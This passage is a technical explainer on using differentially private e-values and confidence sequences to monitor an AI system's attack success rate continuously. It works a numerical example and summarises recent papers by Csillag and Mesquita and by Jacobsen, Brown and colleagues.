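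The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals. The probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate is at least 95%. Researchers can check the intervals as data arrive and stop whenever they like without losing this guarantee (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026).

### Betting against a safety claim

Confidence sequences are usually built from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. Large values are evidence against the claim.

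One way to construct an e-value is to bet against a claim. Suppose a developer claims that the attack success rate is at most 5%. A sceptic starts with 1 dollar. Each successful attack multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.95, and each failed attack multiplies it by 0.95. If the rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the sceptic loses money on average.

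By Ville's inequality, someone making fair or losing bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times their starting money. The team can therefore check the e-value after every batch and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. In the running example, with 40 successes and 360 failures, the e-value is 1.95⁴⁰ × 0.95³⁶⁰, or about 3,800.

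### Private e-values

The exact e-value reveals information about the log, so it needs noise too. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) multiplies the e-value by e^(−ξ), where ξ is random noise. This is the same as subtracting ξ from the e-value's logarithm.

Noise with a mean of zero would break the guarantee. The exponential function is curved, so upward errors raise the e-value by more than downward errors lower it, and the average would exceed 1. Csillag and Mesquita therefore give ξ a positive mean just large enough to make the average of e^(−ξ) equal 1.

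In the betting example, adding one record changes the logarithm of the e-value by at most ln 1.95, or 0.67. At ε = 1, the Laplace version needs noise with a scale of 0.67 and a mean of 0.59, so the noise typically divides the e-value by 1.8. In the running example, the released e-value would be about 2,100 instead of 3,800.

The Laplace version works only if ε is greater than the sensitivity of the logarithm. At ε = 0.5 the sceptic would have to place smaller bets, so evidence would accumulate more slowly. The Gaussian version is always available, but at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 it divides this e-value by about 190 in a typical release.

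The team can multiply the private e-values from successive batches. If each record belongs to only one batch, this uses no more privacy budget than a single batch does. But the budgets add up for a person who appears in several batches, as they do with weekly counts.

The noise added to each batch lowers the logarithm of the example's e-value by 0.59 on average, so very small batches are useless. If the true rate is 10%, the logarithm grows by about 0.021 per attempt, and a batch needs at least 29 attempts to make up for the loss. With 20 attempts per batch, the private e-value would shrink on average even though the claim is false.

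### Reported experiments

Csillag and Mesquita tested their method by monitoring a model that predicts forest cover types. They simulated a change in the data that made the model less accurate. The test combined private e-values from batches of 128 records and raised an alarm when the combined value reached 20. With Gaussian noise, the alarm often came almost as soon as it did without privacy, even at small privacy budgets. The Laplace version was available mostly at the larger budgets.

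The privacy parameters in these tests are not comparable with the ε used elsewhere, because the tests use Rényi differential privacy, which has two parameters, an order α and a budget. At δ = 0.00001, a budget of 0.01 translates to about ε = 0.24 if α is 50, but to about 11.5 if α is 2. Privacy protection in these tests therefore varies a lot at the same stated budget.

In a second experiment, they built intervals for the share of people with diabetes, using up to 100,000 survey records. Building an interval requires a private e-value for each candidate rate, so they tested 50 rates and gave each an equal share of the privacy budget. With a Rényi budget of 10, the intervals closely matched those without privacy at every sample size, while smaller budgets required more data.

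### A confidence sequence from noisy weekly counts

For a yes-or-no rate, readers can test thousands of candidate rates without dividing the privacy budget among them, because the test only post-processes the published noisy counts. For each candidate rate p, they calculate the probability of the published counts if p is the true rate, using the same sum as for an exact interval. They then average this probability over all rates from 0 to 1 and divide the average by the probability at p, which gives an e-value for p. The sequence keeps every rate whose e-value is below 20.

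If the running example's log arrives over four weeks, with 100 attempts per week and ε = 1 for each weekly count, this confidence sequence gives roughly 10% ± 5.8 points after the fourth week. An ordinary corrected interval gives ±3.3 points, but it is valid only if the evaluator had planned to look once, after week four. Being able to look every week therefore makes the interval almost twice as wide.

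Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, work out how fast any private e-value can gather evidence. They consider a test of one distribution P, which is the claim, when the data really come from another distribution Q. In the long run, the logarithm of the best private e-value grows per record by the smallest possible value of

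KL(Q′ ‖ P) + ε · TV(Q′, Q),

where Q′ can be any distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast evidence against P builds up without privacy when the data come from Q′. TV is the total variation distance, which for two yes-or-no rates is simply the difference between them.

For a claimed rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%, the limit at ε = 1 is 0.021 per attempt, the same as without privacy. At that speed, the e-value reaches 20 after about 145 attempts. For these two rates, privacy does not slow the e-value's growth in the long run at any ε above 0.75. At ε = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.0048 per attempt, and the e-value takes about 630 attempts to reach 20.

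Jacobsen and colleagues also give an algorithm that tests one specific rate against another as records arrive one at a time. It suits a developer who has to show that a rate has not risen from 5% to 10%. Its stopping times are within a constant factor of the best possible once the log exceeds a minimum size that the user can set. In their experiments, it consistently needed less data than DP-SPRT, a private version of the classical sequential test. They suggest that their results could help establish how narrow private confidence sequences can be, which is still an open question.
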